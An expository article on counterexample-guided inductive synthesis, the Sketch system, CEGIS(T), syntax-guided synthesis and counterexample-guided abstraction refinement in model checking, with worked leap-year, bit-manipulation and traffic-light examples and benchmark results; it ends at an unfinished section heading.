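# Counterexample-guided synthesis and refinement: what the loops guarantee, and what is left without a formal specification

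## What a counterexample-guided loop is

A counterexample-guided loop is a method for finding something that has to work in every case, such as a computer program. One party makes a proposal, and a second party looks for a case in which it fails. If the second party finds one, the next proposal has to handle that case and all the earlier ones. Computer scientists have built automatic loops of this kind to write and to check programs, and have proved theorems about what the loops guarantee. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue about their own proposals in much the same way, but they don't have such theorems.

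Suppose someone wants a rule for identifying leap years and has a friend with a complete table of the Gregorian calendar. The first attempt is "divisible by 4". The friend checks the table and returns 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. The second attempt, "divisible by 4 but not by 100", is right about 1900 but wrongly excludes 2000. The third, "divisible by 4, and not by 100 unless also by 400", matches the whole table. The friend never explained the calendar and only supplied two counterexamples. Two were enough only because the proposer tried simple rules. The rule "divisible by 4, except 1900 itself" would still have failed on years such as 1800 and 2100.

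The proposer is called the synthesizer, each proposed rule is a candidate, and the candidate space is the set of everything the synthesizer may propose. The friend is the verifier. The table serves as the specification, a formal statement of what counts as correct, precise enough for a machine to check a candidate against it. A counterexample is a specific input, run or situation in which the candidate violates the specification, such as the year 1900 for the first rule. In automated versions, the synthesizer and verifier usually both rely on a solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. A SAT solver does this for formulas over true-or-false variables, and an SMT solver adds arithmetic and other theories.

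### From "for all inputs" to a list of inputs

Write P for a program, x for an input, and spec(x, P(x)) for the statement that P's output on x is acceptable. The synthesis problem is then to find a P that makes the following true:

there is a program P such that for all inputs x, spec(x, P(x)) holds,

or in symbols ∃P ∀x spec(x, P(x)). Solar-Lezama (2013), in *Program sketching*, gives the problem this form for Sketch, a system that fills the gaps in unfinished programs.

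The problem is hard because the "for all" is nested inside the "there is", so a single P must work for every input. Solvers are good at finding one unknown that meets a list of conditions, but here every possible input adds a condition to the list. Even simple problems in Sketch can have 2³² inputs, and some have as many as 2¹²⁸. There can be more than 2³⁰⁰ candidates, so it is infeasible to try each one on every input.

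Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, gets round this by keeping a short list E of inputs, which in Solar-Lezama's version starts with a single random one. Each round then has two steps:

1. The synthesizer looks for a P that is right on every input in E. Since E is finite, the "for all" has become an ordinary chain of conditions, spec(x₁, P(x₁)) and spec(x₂, P(x₂)) and so on, with P as the only unknown.
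2. The verifier holds that P fixed and looks through the whole input space for an x on which spec(x, P(x)) is false. Now x is the only unknown. If the verifier finds one, x joins E and the loop returns to the first step. If not, the loop stops and outputs P.

Considering only the few inputs in E never makes the synthesizer rule out a correct program, because a program that is correct on all inputs is also correct on E. The second step is still necessary because a program that is correct on E may be wrong on other inputs.

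Solar-Lezama treats whether E stays short as an empirical matter. His hypothesis is that most problems programmers pose have a small set of inputs such that any program correct on those is correct on all inputs. His example is a routine that removes an element from a doubly linked list, in which each record points to both its neighbours. Besides the common case of an element in the middle, the routine can go wrong at the head of the list, at the tail, and in a list of one element. A program that handles these few cases correctly will very likely handle the rest, and the programmer does not have to know the cases beforehand because the verifier finds them. Solar-Lezama also constructs problems on which the hypothesis fails. With finitely many inputs and candidates, the loop is then slow, perhaps hopelessly so, but its answer is still correct.

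The formula spec(x, P(x)) applies to one input at a time, so it cannot express every requirement. To cover requirements such as certain security policies, Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, define a specification as the set of all programs that count as correct. For example, if a secret must not influence a program's output, showing a violation requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret.

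### "Correct" and "no counterexample found"

Jha and Seshia describe the whole process as a dialogue between a learner and an oracle. The learner has no direct access to the specification and can only query the oracle, so what it can achieve depends heavily on which queries the oracle can answer.

In a correctness query, the learner submits a candidate and asks whether it is correct. The oracle answers "yes", or "no" with a counterexample. It must produce a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong, so a "yes" amounts to a proof that the candidate is correct. In a counterexample query, the learner asks only whether the oracle has a counterexample. The oracle returns one if it can find one and otherwise gives an empty reply, in which case the candidate may still be wrong.

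The leap-year friend can give either kind of answer. If the table covers only the years 1901 to 2099, the rule "divisible by 4" fits every year in it, so the friend finds no counterexample even though the rule is wrong. If the table covers any 400 consecutive years, the friend can say "correct" for all years, because the Gregorian pattern and each of the three rules repeat every 400 years. The second table is only about twice as long as the first. Checking it proves the rule because the repetition ensures that no year outside the table can differ from those in it.

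Verifiers of the weaker kind are common because verification is undecidable for many classes of programs, meaning that no algorithm returns the right yes or no in every case. A tool may still be able to report real failures. Jha and Seshia include the counterexample query to model such tools, and they base their definition of standard CEGIS on it because many implementations have a verifier that cannot certify correctness. If the verifier can certify correctness, the correctness query replaces the counterexample query. Sketch's verifier falls between the two because it proves a program correct only for inputs up to a bound that the user sets.

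When random tests find no counterexample, we can calculate how strong that evidence is. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a learner that draws random cases instead of asking whether its hypothesis is right. If a candidate is wrong on a fraction ε of cases, weighted by how often they come up, then m independent draws all miss the error with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The leap-year rule "divisible by 4" is wrong in 3 years out of 400, so a hundred years drawn evenly from the 400-year cycle would miss the error with probability 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 47 per cent. With a thousand draws, the probability falls to roughly one in 1,900. Passing the tests still shows only that the candidate is probably wrong on few cases, and only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests.

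### Five guarantees

The theorems about these loops can be sorted into five guarantees.

1. Genuine counterexamples: every failure that the loop acts on is a real violation of the specification.
2. Sound acceptance: a candidate that the loop accepts satisfies the specification in every case covered.
3. Elimination: a counterexample permanently rules out every candidate that fails on it.
4. Termination: the loop stops after finitely many rounds.
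5. Detection of impossibility: if no candidate is correct, the loop reports this.

A verifier can provide genuine counterexamples without sound acceptance, or sound acceptance without genuine counterexamples. A test suite that runs the actual program reports only real failures but may miss many. A tool that examines a simplified model of a system may catch every failure but also report some that the real system cannot produce, which are called spurious counterexamples.

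The synthesizer has to eliminate every candidate that a counterexample shows to be wrong, not only the one that just failed. The year 1900 rules out "divisible by 4", but also "every even year" and "every year that ends in 00", which nobody had proposed yet. Solar-Lezama's algorithm does this by using a logical formula to represent the set of all candidates that are right on every input so far. Each counterexample adds a constraint to the formula and shrinks the set. A proposer who remembers only the latest failure can respond to 1900 with "divisible by 4 but not by 100", respond to 2000 by going back to "divisible by 4", get 1900 again, and repeat the cycle forever.

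Every round that does not end the loop eliminates at least the current candidate, so a loop over N candidates terminates within N rounds, provided that each solver call finishes. If the candidate space is infinite, this bound does not apply and the loop may run forever.

A few inputs can be enough to prove that no candidate is correct. Suppose the proposer may only offer rules of the form "divisible by n", for some whole number n. The years 1904 and 1908 were leap years, so n must divide both, and therefore their difference, 4. But then n also divides 1900, which was not a leap year. These three inputs rule out all of the infinitely many candidates. In general, if no candidate is right on every input in the short list E, none is right on all inputs, so Solar-Lezama's algorithm stops and reports that the problem has no solution. This report could be wrong if a false counterexample in E excludes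 the one correct candidate, or if the synthesizer stops searching too early and treats the failed search as proof that no candidate exists. Even when the report is right, it covers only the candidate space, and a correct leap-year rule may exist outside it. An incomplete verifier does not make the report false, but it may accept a wrong candidate before the loop gets that far.

All five guarantees are relative to the specification. If the friend has a table of the Julian calendar, in which 1900 was a leap year, the loop will accept "divisible by 4" in the first round, with a valid proof. Every guarantee holds, but the rule is wrong for the calendar we use today. No theorem about the loop shows that the specification matches what people wanted, so a mistake in the specification carries over into the result.

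### Forerunners

Ehud Shapiro developed an early version of the idea at Yale around 1980. His paper *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) turned the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers make bold conjectures and try to refute them, into a procedure for constructing logical theories and programs from examples. His doctoral thesis, which MIT Press published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), dealt with existing programs that contain errors.

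*A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes a method that starts when a user notices a wrong result. The debugger repeats the computation and records it as a tree, with the wrong result at the root and the computations that contributed to it on the branches below. It then picks points in the tree and asks the user, "Did you expect this computation to produce this result?" A wrong result at some point need not mean that the code there is faulty, since it may have received a wrong value from below. So the debugger searches for a point whose own result is wrong while all the results directly beneath it are right, and reports the code at that point as faulty. Such a point always exists, because following wrong results down from the root eventually leads to one with no wrong results directly beneath it. Unlike CEGIS, this method has no written specification.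 The user compares each result with an intention that only they know, and a mistaken answer can lead the debugger to the wrong code.

The theory of learning from such answers came from Dana Angluin, who supervised Shapiro's thesis. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise. The learner may ask whether a string belongs to the set. It may also make an equivalence query, which asks whether its hypothesis is correct and, if not, for a string on which it is wrong. Angluin proved that these two kinds of query are enough to learn any regular language exactly. Jha and Seshia count her learner as an instance of their framework, with the equivalence query as the special case of a correctness query in which only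 one language is correct.

In a poker example from Angluin's 1988 paper, the learner must describe all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. It guesses "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because it fits the description but the first hand loses. A queen-high hand against a jack-high hand is another, because the first hand wins without any cards of equal value. The teacher may return either, and Angluin requires a learning method to succeed no matter which counterexample it receives.

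Angluin wrote that when the source of information is a human expert, it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries, and she suggested random tests as a practical substitute. An expert can say whether one poker hand beats another far more easily than whether a general description of winning hands has an exception.

At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, people play both roles. A builder proposes a way of training an AI system to behave as intended, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which the proposal would fail. This resembles CEGIS, but there is no formal specification for checking whether the breaker is right, and it is an open question how many of the five guarantees hold without one.

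## Sketch: completing a program against a full specification

CEGIS in the form described above comes from Sketch, a programming language that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). A programmer using Sketch writes the same function twice. One version is short, slow and easy to read. The other is fast but unfinished, with a hole, written ??, wherever the right constant is hard to work out. The compiler fills the holes so that the two versions give the same output on every input. The slow version is a full specification because running it gives the correct output for any input.

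An earlier system called StreamBit also completed sketches, but by transforming the specification step by step with rewrite rules. Each rule preserved the meaning of the program, so the result had to be correct. But programmers had to express their own ideas as rewrite rules, and only one of StreamBit's authors could write non-trivial sketches. In Sketch, the compiler can try any way of filling the holes, and a verifier rejects the wrong ones.

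Each hole stands for a constant, which can control the program's structure as well as a number in a formula. A hole in the condition of an if-statement lets the compiler choose between two pieces of code, and a hole in a loop's repeat count lets it choose how many steps the program takes. One of the test problems is to count the 1s in a word, which is a fixed-length string of bits. The fast method adds up neighbouring groups of bits in parallel, using shifts and masks that are easy to get wrong. The programmer writes one line with holes for the shift and the masks, and leaves another hole for the number of times the line repeats. For 16-bit words, the compiler filled in shifts of 1, 2, 8 and 4, which work as well as the textbook order of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

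### The formula and the algorithm

The compiler first unrolls the loops and translates both programs into Boolean functions, which take bits and return bits. The specification becomes a function P of the m input bits. The sketch becomes a function S of the same m input bits and k further bits that hold the contents of the holes. Writing x for the input and c for the contents of the holes, the compiler has to solve

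∃c ∈ {0,1}ᵏ ∀x ∈ {0,1}ᵐ: P(x) = S(x, c).

P now stands for the reference program, which stays the same throughout, and each value of c is a candidate. The algorithm uses one SAT solver as the synthesizer and another as the verifier:

1. Start with an empty list E and pick a random input x.
2. Add x to E.
3. Ask the synthesizer for a c such that P(x) = S(x, c) for every x in E.
4. If there is no such c, stop and report that the sketch is buggy, meaning that no contents of the holes make it match the specification.
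5. Otherwise, keep this c fixed and ask the verifier for an input x on which P(x) ≠ S(x, c).
6. If the verifier finds one, return to line 2 with it. If there is none, stop and output c.

In line 3 the inputs are known, so the compiler can run the specification on them and replace P(x) with the output. A long specification therefore does not make the synthesizer's problem harder. The verifier's problem in line 5 contains the whole specification, but the holes are already filled.

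### A run on 3-bit words

Solar-Lezama and colleagues use the task of isolating the rightmost 0 in a word. The output should have a single 1, in the position where the input has its rightmost 0, so 011 becomes 100. If the input has no 0, the output is all zeros. The slow version goes through the bits one at a time. For the fast version, the programmer remembers only that the trick involves additions, a negation and an AND, and writes the sketch

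NOT(x + a) AND (x + b),

where a and b are holes and NOT and AND act on each bit separately.

With 3-bit words, the example is small enough to work through by hand. The words are the numbers 0 to 7, and sums wrap around, so 7 + 1 = 0. The correct outputs for inputs 0 to 7 are 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1 and 0. There are 8 × 8 = 64 choices of (a, b). Suppose the random first input is 7.

| Round | Inputs in E | Choices left | Candidate (a, b) | Counterexample |
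|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | 7, 0 | 5 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 7, 0, 1 | 2 | (4, 1) | 3 |
| 4 | 7, 0, 1, 3 | 1 | (0, 1) | none |

For input 7 the output must be 0, so 7 + b may have a 1 only where 7 + a also has one. This allows three of the four combinations at each bit position, leaving 3³ = 27 choices for (a, b). The synthesizer happens to pick (0, 0), which computes NOT x AND x. This is always 0, so the candidate is right on 7 and wrong on every other input.

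The verifier returns input 0, for which the output should be 1. Only (0, 1), (2, 1), (4, 1), (6, 1) and (6, 5) give the correct output on both 7 and 0. The verifier could also have returned 3, which would have left nine choices instead of five. The synthesizer now proposes (2, 1). On input 1, this gives NOT 3 AND 2, or 100 AND 010, which is 0 instead of 2. Adding 1 to the list eliminates (2, 1) and also (6, 1) and (6, 5), which the synthesizer had never proposed. This leaves (0, 1) and (4, 1), but (4, 1) fails on input 3, where it gives 0 instead of 4.

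The last candidate, NOT x AND (x + 1), is right on all eight inputs. Adding 1 to a word turns the 1s at its right end into 0s and the rightmost 0 into a 1, and leaves the bits further left unchanged. The AND then keeps only the bit that changed from 0 to 1. The synthesizer had to consider four of the eight inputs. Solar-Lezama reports that completing the same sketch for 32-bit words, which have more than four billion possible inputs, takes less than a second. Completing it to isolate the rightmost 1 instead also takes less than a second and gives NOT(x − 1) AND x.

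### Proving the guarantees

If the compiler translates both programs faithfully and the SAT solvers are correct, Sketch provides all five guarantees. Each counterexample is genuine because it is an input on which the two programs give different outputs, which anyone can confirm by running both. Acceptance is sound because the verifier accepts a candidate only when no input makes the outputs differ. Elimination holds because Sketch never removes an input from E, and every new candidate must be correct on every input in E.

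The loop terminates because no counterexample can occur twice. Each round's candidate is right on every input in E, so an input on which it is wrong cannot already be in E. E starts with one input and gains a new one in each failed round. If the loop reaches round 2ᵐ, E contains all 2ᵐ possible inputs, and any candidate the synthesizer still finds is right everywhere. The loop therefore takes at most 2ᵐ rounds, which is 8 in the 3-bit example.

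The loop is also limited to one round per candidate, which allows at most 2ᵏ rounds. Solar-Lezama's 2013 article gives the larger of the two limits as the bound, which is correct but weaker than necessary because both limits apply at once. *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement* (2026) gives the smaller one for the same kind of loop.

The loop can also detect when a sketch cannot be completed. Suppose the programmer had written only x + a. Input 7 requires 7 + a = 0, so a must be 1. The verifier then finds that input 2 gives 3 instead of 1. But 2 + a = 1 requires a = 7, so no value of a works for both inputs, and the loop reports a buggy sketch after considering two inputs. In principle, the compiler can use this loop to complete any sketch or show that it cannot be completed.

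In practice, the synthesizer's result depends on how large a number each hole may contain. Large ranges can make the Boolean functions grow exponentially, so the compiler can begin with a small range and try a larger one if the synthesizer fails. Each failure shows only that no solution exists within the range just tried.

The termination proof also doesn't guarantee that the loop is fast. With 32 input bits, the proof allows more than four billion rounds, and each round makes the synthesizer's formula longer. Solar-Lezama and colleagues point out that the loop needs more than polynomial space in the worst case. They accept this because it lets them use ordinary, highly developed SAT solvers on a problem from a harder class than those solvers are built for.

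### The proof covers a finite program

All of this applies to finite programs, which take inputs of bounded size and stop after a bounded number of steps. A program that multiplies two matrices of known size is finite, but one that searches an arbitrary binary tree is not. If a function works on words or numbers of any length, the programmer has to choose a length before the compiler can check it.

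Karatsuba's method for multiplying large integers shows what this means. Schoolbook multiplication takes a number of steps proportional to N² for numbers with N digits, while Karatsuba's takes about N^1.585. Both numbers are split into halves, x = x₁b + x₀ and y = y₁b + y₀, where b is a power of the base. Multiplying these out directly takes four products of half-length numbers. The sketch keeps x₁y₁ and x₀y₀, allows only one more product, and leaves holes for what goes into it and for the factors in front of all three. A correct completion is

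xy = (b² + b)x₁y₁ − b(x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀) + (b + 1)x₀y₀.

(Solar-Lezama and colleagues print a plus sign before the middle term. This must be a slip, because for 10 × 10 in base 10 it would give 120.)

The compiler completed and verified this sketch for 12-bit numbers (N = 12). The authors state that the program is correct for every N, but that the programmer has to establish this separately because the system's result applies only to the version it checked. Solar-Lezama's later article describes similar limits for most of the problems involving integers, where the verifier tried only values from 0 to 8. The resulting programs were correct in general, but he could confirm this only by examining them by hand.

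A proof for one word size may not hold for another. In the 3-bit example, adding 8 to a word changes nothing, so NOT(x + 8) AND (x + 1) is correct on all eight inputs, and a verifier that checked only 3-bit words would accept it. On 4-bit words, the same expression returns 0 for input 7, where it should return 8.

Programs that run several threads at once need a further bound. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (2009), Solar-Lezama describes a sketch of a barrier, a mechanism that makes each thread wait at a certain point until all have arrived. Here a counterexample is an order of events that leads to a failure, and the synthesizer must work out which other candidates would fail in the same way. On a laptop, Sketch completed the barrier in under three minutes, with a proof for three threads passing it three times.

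### How many rounds and how much time

The largest experiment in the 2006 paper concerns AES, the standard encryption cipher. AES repeatedly applies a round of operations to a 128-bit block. Fast implementations replace most of each round with lookups in precomputed tables. A programmer would normally need to understand the algebra behind the cipher and write a separate program to calculate the tables. Solar-Lezama and colleagues instead copied the official description as the specification and left the tables' entire contents as a hole. Each of the four tables has 256 entries of 32 bits, so the hole contains 32,768 unknown bits in total.

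The loop took 655 rounds and about 79 minutes, of which the synthesizer used 791 seconds and the verifier 3,942. For the last ten rounds, the synthesizer's average time per round rose from 1.2 to 3.4 seconds, and the verifier's from about 5 to 50 seconds, even though the authors switched to a stronger solver for these checks. The finished code encrypted 50,000 blocks in 21.3 milliseconds, against 19.7 for the hand-optimized code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The specification itself took almost 20 seconds.

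Unlike Karatsuba multiplication, an AES round always takes inputs of the same size, so the proof covers every possible block and key. The block alone has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so 655 inputs are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. But 655 is a lot compared with the other problems, because any one input uses at most 16 of the 1,024 table entries and provides no information about the rest. It takes at least 64 inputs to use every entry once.

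The paper also reports results for smaller problems run on a 1.3 GHz Pentium 3. The table below shows the largest version of each, with AES for comparison.

| Problem | Input bits | Unknown bits | Rounds | Synthesizer (s) | Verifier (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial division | 15 | 90 | 4 | 0.9 | 97.9 |
| Karatsuba multiplication | 12 | 63 | 8 | 51.7 | 1.6 |
| Counting 1s | 16 | 173 | 21 | 1,016.9 | 2.3 |
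| Parity | 32 | 45 | 24 | 52.0 | 3.1 |
| Binary logarithm | 24 | 429 | 52 | 1,006.9 | 2.7 |
| Reversing the bits | 64 | 522 | 59 | 90.9 | 8.2 |
| Error-detecting code (CRC) | 32 | 8,192 | 511 | 223.5 | 589.0 |
| AES round | 256 | 32,768 | 655 | 791 | 3,942 |

Solar-Lezama and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknown bits, not to the size of the input space. The table clearly shows that rounds don't grow in proportion to the input space, since reversing the bits of a 64-bit word took 59 rounds although there are 2⁶⁴ inputs. The evidence that they grow in proportion to the unknown bits is weaker. AES had 50 unknown bits per round, and parity had about two. The parity sketch also had 45 unknown bits at every word length, yet its rounds rose from 4 to 24 as the words grew from 4 to 32 bits.

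Solar-Lezama later compared the number of rounds with the number of distinct programs that a sketch can produce, since different ways of filling the holes often give the same program. On average, the loop needed one more round for every 15 bits or so added to the size of this candidate space, and the fit explained about two thirds of the variation. His worst case was adding two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in an empty table. Each input reveals only one entry, so the loop had to try every input. Researchers have also proved general bounds on the number of counterexamples.

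Fewer rounds do not necessarily mean a faster answer. In a separate series of runs on counting the 1s in a 16-bit word, the original sketch took 31 rounds and 1,594 seconds. Specifying that the first shift is 1 and that each later shift is a multiple of the one before cut the time to 22 seconds, but the loop still took 29 rounds. Specifying that the two masks in each step are equal cut the rounds to 16, but the time only to 178 seconds. The programmer's knowledge of the solution can therefore affect the running time more than the number of counterexamples does.

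Solar-Lezama compared Sketch with 2clsQ and Quantor, two competition-winning solvers for formulas that combine "there is" and "for all". On the easiest of four problems, Sketch took 0.1 seconds and 2clsQ took 94. 2clsQ solved none of the other three. Quantor was about as fast as Sketch on the two easier problems but ran out of memory on the harder ones. Solar-Lezama does not expect CEGIS to win on arbitrary formulas of this type. Its advantage is on sketches, where a few inputs usually determine the answer.

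### When a counterexample removes only one candidate

Some counterexamples eliminate only one candidate. *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories* (Abate, David and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that must be negative for x below 334,455 and 0 from there on. Suppose the program's form is fixed as "if x < ? then −1, else 0" and the synthesizer only has to find the constant. It tries 0, and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0. It tries 1, and the verifier returns x = 1. If this continues, the loop tries 334,455 wrong constants before the right one. The verifier could have eliminated them all in the first round by returning x = 334,454, but the algorithm doesn't require it to choose the most useful counterexample.

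CEGIS(T) adds a solver for a mathematical theory T, such as linear arithmetic. When a candidate fails, the solver replaces all the candidate's constants with variables and checks whether any values of them would make the program correct on every input. If so, the search ends. If not, the loop eliminates at once every program that differs from the candidate only in its constants.

In the example, the synthesizer might begin with the program that always returns 0. Replacing the 0 with a variable gives "always return v". But v would have to be negative for small x and 0 for large x, so the solver rules out all constant programs at once. The next candidate might be "if x < 100 then −3, else 1", which has the right form, but the constants 100 and 1 are wrong. The solver replaces all three constants with variables and finds the values 334,455, −1 and 0, so the search takes two rounds instead of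 hundreds of thousands.

Abate and colleagues tested this on 80 problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Plain CEGIS solved 35, and CEGIS(T) with an SMT solver in the added role solved 56. CVC4, a leading SMT solver with its own synthesizer, solved 30. Most of CEGIS(T)'s gain over plain CEGIS came from a group of 48 problems, which ask for a condition that holds throughout a program's run and often involve unusual constants. CEGIS(T) solved 33 of these, plain CEGIS 16 and CVC4 6. CVC4 did better on a group of seven problems that need long programs with many comparisons, solving all of them while CEGIS(T) solved three. It was also much faster on the problems it did solve. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CVC4, because Abate and colleagues removed the templates that normally accompany many of these problems, and they note that CVC4's developers may not have fully tested it for such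 use.

### Syntax-guided synthesis and current solvers

These templates belong to syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS, a common format that lets researchers run different synthesizers on the same problems. The user provides a logical formula as the specification and a grammar that, like a sketch, defines which programs are allowed. The formula can be more permissive than a reference program. For example, Abate and colleagues specify rounding x up to a power of two by requiring the result to be a power of two, at least x and at most 2x. For x = 4, both 4 and 8 meet these conditions, while a reference program would allow only one of them.

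Developers of synthesizers competed on SyGuS problems until 2019. According to *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (2019), CVC4 solved the most problems in the general track, 448, and 85 of the 88 problems on linear arithmetic with conditions. CVC4 can solve some of these without a CEGIS loop, by assuming that no correct program exists and extracting a program from the proof that this assumption is false. Its successor, cvc5, is still a standard baseline, including for language models used as synthesizers. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) describes cvc5's answers as correct by construction, although the researchers also checked them.

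The loop is still widely used. In *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026), the synthesizer turns each counterexample into a rule about the text of programs, which excludes many candidates without running them. *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde* (2026) applies CEGIS to databases that process several transactions at once. The candidates are records of which transactions read and wrote which data, and the loop looks for one that a given set of database rules forbids. The paper proves that the loop's answers are correct and that it finds an answer if one exists within a size limit. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a version for systems with real-valued quantities. The synthesizer works from finitely many points, but an SMT solver checks each candidate over the entire domain.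 The termination proof above does not apply to this version because it requires a finite set of inputs.

*Synthesis Benchmarks for Automated Reasoning* (Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues, 2025) measures how well current solvers perform. It collects 290 problems, 253 of them new, in which the specification is a formula and the program must avoid certain symbols. One problem is to compute a number at least as large as x₁ + x₂ without using addition, which can be done by doubling the larger of the two. With one minute per problem, cvc5 solved 80, Synthesiz3 solved 90, and Vampire, which extracts programs from mathematical proofs, solved 73. Together they solved 140, just under half.

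The three solvers together solved 123 of the 180 problems without recursion, but only 17 of the 110 that involve recursively defined functions on numbers, lists or trees. Vampire solved all 17, cvc5 solved three of them and Synthesiz3 none. In these problems a list or tree can be of any size, so proving a program correct may require induction. Sketch avoids the need for induction by fixing the size in advance.

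## Model checking with a simplified model: counterexamples that may be false

Sketch's verifier works on the program itself, so every counterexample it returns is a real failure. Many circuits and programs are too large for this, so engineers check a simplified model instead. A counterexample from the model may be spurious, meaning that the real system cannot fail that way. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, detects spurious counterexamples and uses them to correct the model.

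CEGAR is a method for model checking, which verifies whether a system satisfies its specification. Model checking represents the system as a graph, where each state is one combination of values of the system's variables and transitions lead from each state to the states that can come next. A run is a path through the graph from an initial state. The specification is a formula of temporal logic, which can express claims such as "p always holds" or "p will hold at some point". The model checker explores the graph and reports either that the formula holds or that it fails, if possible with a run that violates it.

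The graph quickly becomes too large. Two variables with four values each and one with two values give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and every additional on-off variable doubles the number. A circuit with 500 one-bit memory elements can have 2⁵⁰⁰ states, which is more than 10¹⁵⁰. Computer scientists call this the state explosion problem. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1987 breakthrough by Ken McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. He used compact diagrams to represent whole sets of states instead of listing them one by one. This let him verify examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later improvements raised the number to more than 10¹²⁰. Large industrial designs were often still too large to verify, so engineers simplified them by hand, which took a lot of creativity and insight.

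### Merging states

The usual way to simplify a graph is to sort its states into groups and treat each group as a single abstract state. The abstract model has a transition from group A to group B if some state in A has a transition to some state in B. A group is initial if it contains an initial state. This construction is called existential abstraction.

The abstract model has every behaviour of the real system. If we replace each state in a real run with its group, every step is a transition in the abstract model. But the abstract model usually has extra behaviours. One real transition may enter a group at one state while another leaves the group from a different state. The abstract model lets a run take both in succession, even if no real run can get from the first state to the second.

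*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose we merge green and yellow into a single state, "go". The real transition from red to green becomes a transition from red to go, and the one from yellow to red becomes a transition from go to red. The one from green to yellow becomes a transition from go to itself, because both of its states are now part of go.

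The abstract model is enough to prove that the light is never red twice in a row, because its only transition out of red leads to go. If the real light had a run with two reds in a row, the abstract model would have one too.

The same argument works for any property that must hold on every run, provided that merged states agree on every basic statement in the specification. If such a property holds in the abstract model, it holds on the abstract run that corresponds to any given real run. Each real state agrees with its group on every basic statement, so the property holds on the real run too. Green and yellow are both "not red", so we may merge them if red is the only color in the specification, but not if yellow also appears there. Clarke and colleagues write their specifications in ACTL*, a temporal logic that can express only claims about all runs. The result does not extend to claims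 that some run exists, because the abstract model can have runs that the real system lacks, such as one where the traffic light stays on go forever.

Now suppose we want to prove that the light will always turn red again, which is true of the real light. The abstract model allows the run red, go, go, go and so on forever, so the model checker reports a violation. This counterexample is spurious because it repeats the transition from green to yellow, which the real light can make only once before it turns red.

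A simplified model can instead leave out some of the system's behaviours. Every failure of the model is then a failure of the system, but the system may have other failures that the model lacks. CEGAR starts from a model with extra behaviours because a proof that this model has no failures also holds for the system, and the loop can remove false alarms by refining the model.

### Replaying the counterexample

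The loop has four steps:

1. Build an initial abstract model.
2. Check the specification on the abstract model. If it holds, stop, because it also holds for the real system.
3. If there is a counterexample, try to replay it on the real system. If the whole run can be replayed, stop and report a real failure.
4. Otherwise, find the first step that cannot be replayed, split the abstract state just before it, and return to step 2.

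Clarke and colleagues build the initial model from the conditions in the program's text. In one of their examples, the variables x and y each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and the program tests whether x = y, whether x < y and whether y = 2. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same answers to all three tests, so they go into the same group. The nine pairs form five groups in total. Robert Kurshan's earlier method, localization reduction, also added detail in response to spurious counterexamples, but it could only include a variable completely or leave it out. Grouping by conditions lets the model keep only some of the differences between a variable's values.

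To replay a counterexample, the algorithm tracks all the real states the system could be in after each step. For the traffic light, it starts with {red}. The next abstract state is go, and the only state in go that can follow red is green, so the set is {green}. One step later it is {yellow}. The next abstract state is go again, but yellow leads only to red, so the set is empty and the replay fails.

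The algorithm has found two states in go that should be separate. A real run can reach yellow at this point but cannot continue into go from there, so Clarke and colleagues call yellow a dead-end state. Green has a transition into go, which is why the abstract model allowed the step, but no real run that follows the counterexample can be at green at this point. They call green a bad state. Splitting go into green and yellow removes the false run, and the second check proves that the light always turns red again.

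The refined model of the traffic light is the original three-state system, so the abstraction saved nothing. In larger systems, the loop may need to restore only a few of the distinctions between states that the abstraction removed. Another example in the same paper has twelve states in four groups of three, and a counterexample that visits the groups in order. The replay can start in states 1, 2 and 3 and continue to 4, 5 and 6, but in the third group it reaches only state 9, which has no transition to the fourth group. States 7 and 8 are unreachable, and only 7 has a transition to the fourth group. The algorithm has to separate 7 from 9, but it can put 8 with either of them and leave the other three groups as they are.

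A counterexample that repeats forever, such as red, go, go and so on, raises the question of when the replay can stop. Several real loops of different lengths may correspond to one abstract loop, and waiting for the sets of states to repeat could take exponentially many steps. There is a much shorter test. If an abstract state in the loop contains n real states, a run that passes through it n + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and it can then repeat the part in between forever. So if n + 1 passes can be replayed, the counterexample is real, and if not, it is spurious. (The 2000 paper gives the number as n, which must be one too few, because red, green, yellow is a real run that passes through go twice.)

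A spurious counterexample may also lie close to a real one, so before splitting any abstract states, the tool searches the real states along the abstract counterexample for a violation. The search adds a little time when there is none, but it often finds a real failure sooner.

### What the loop revises

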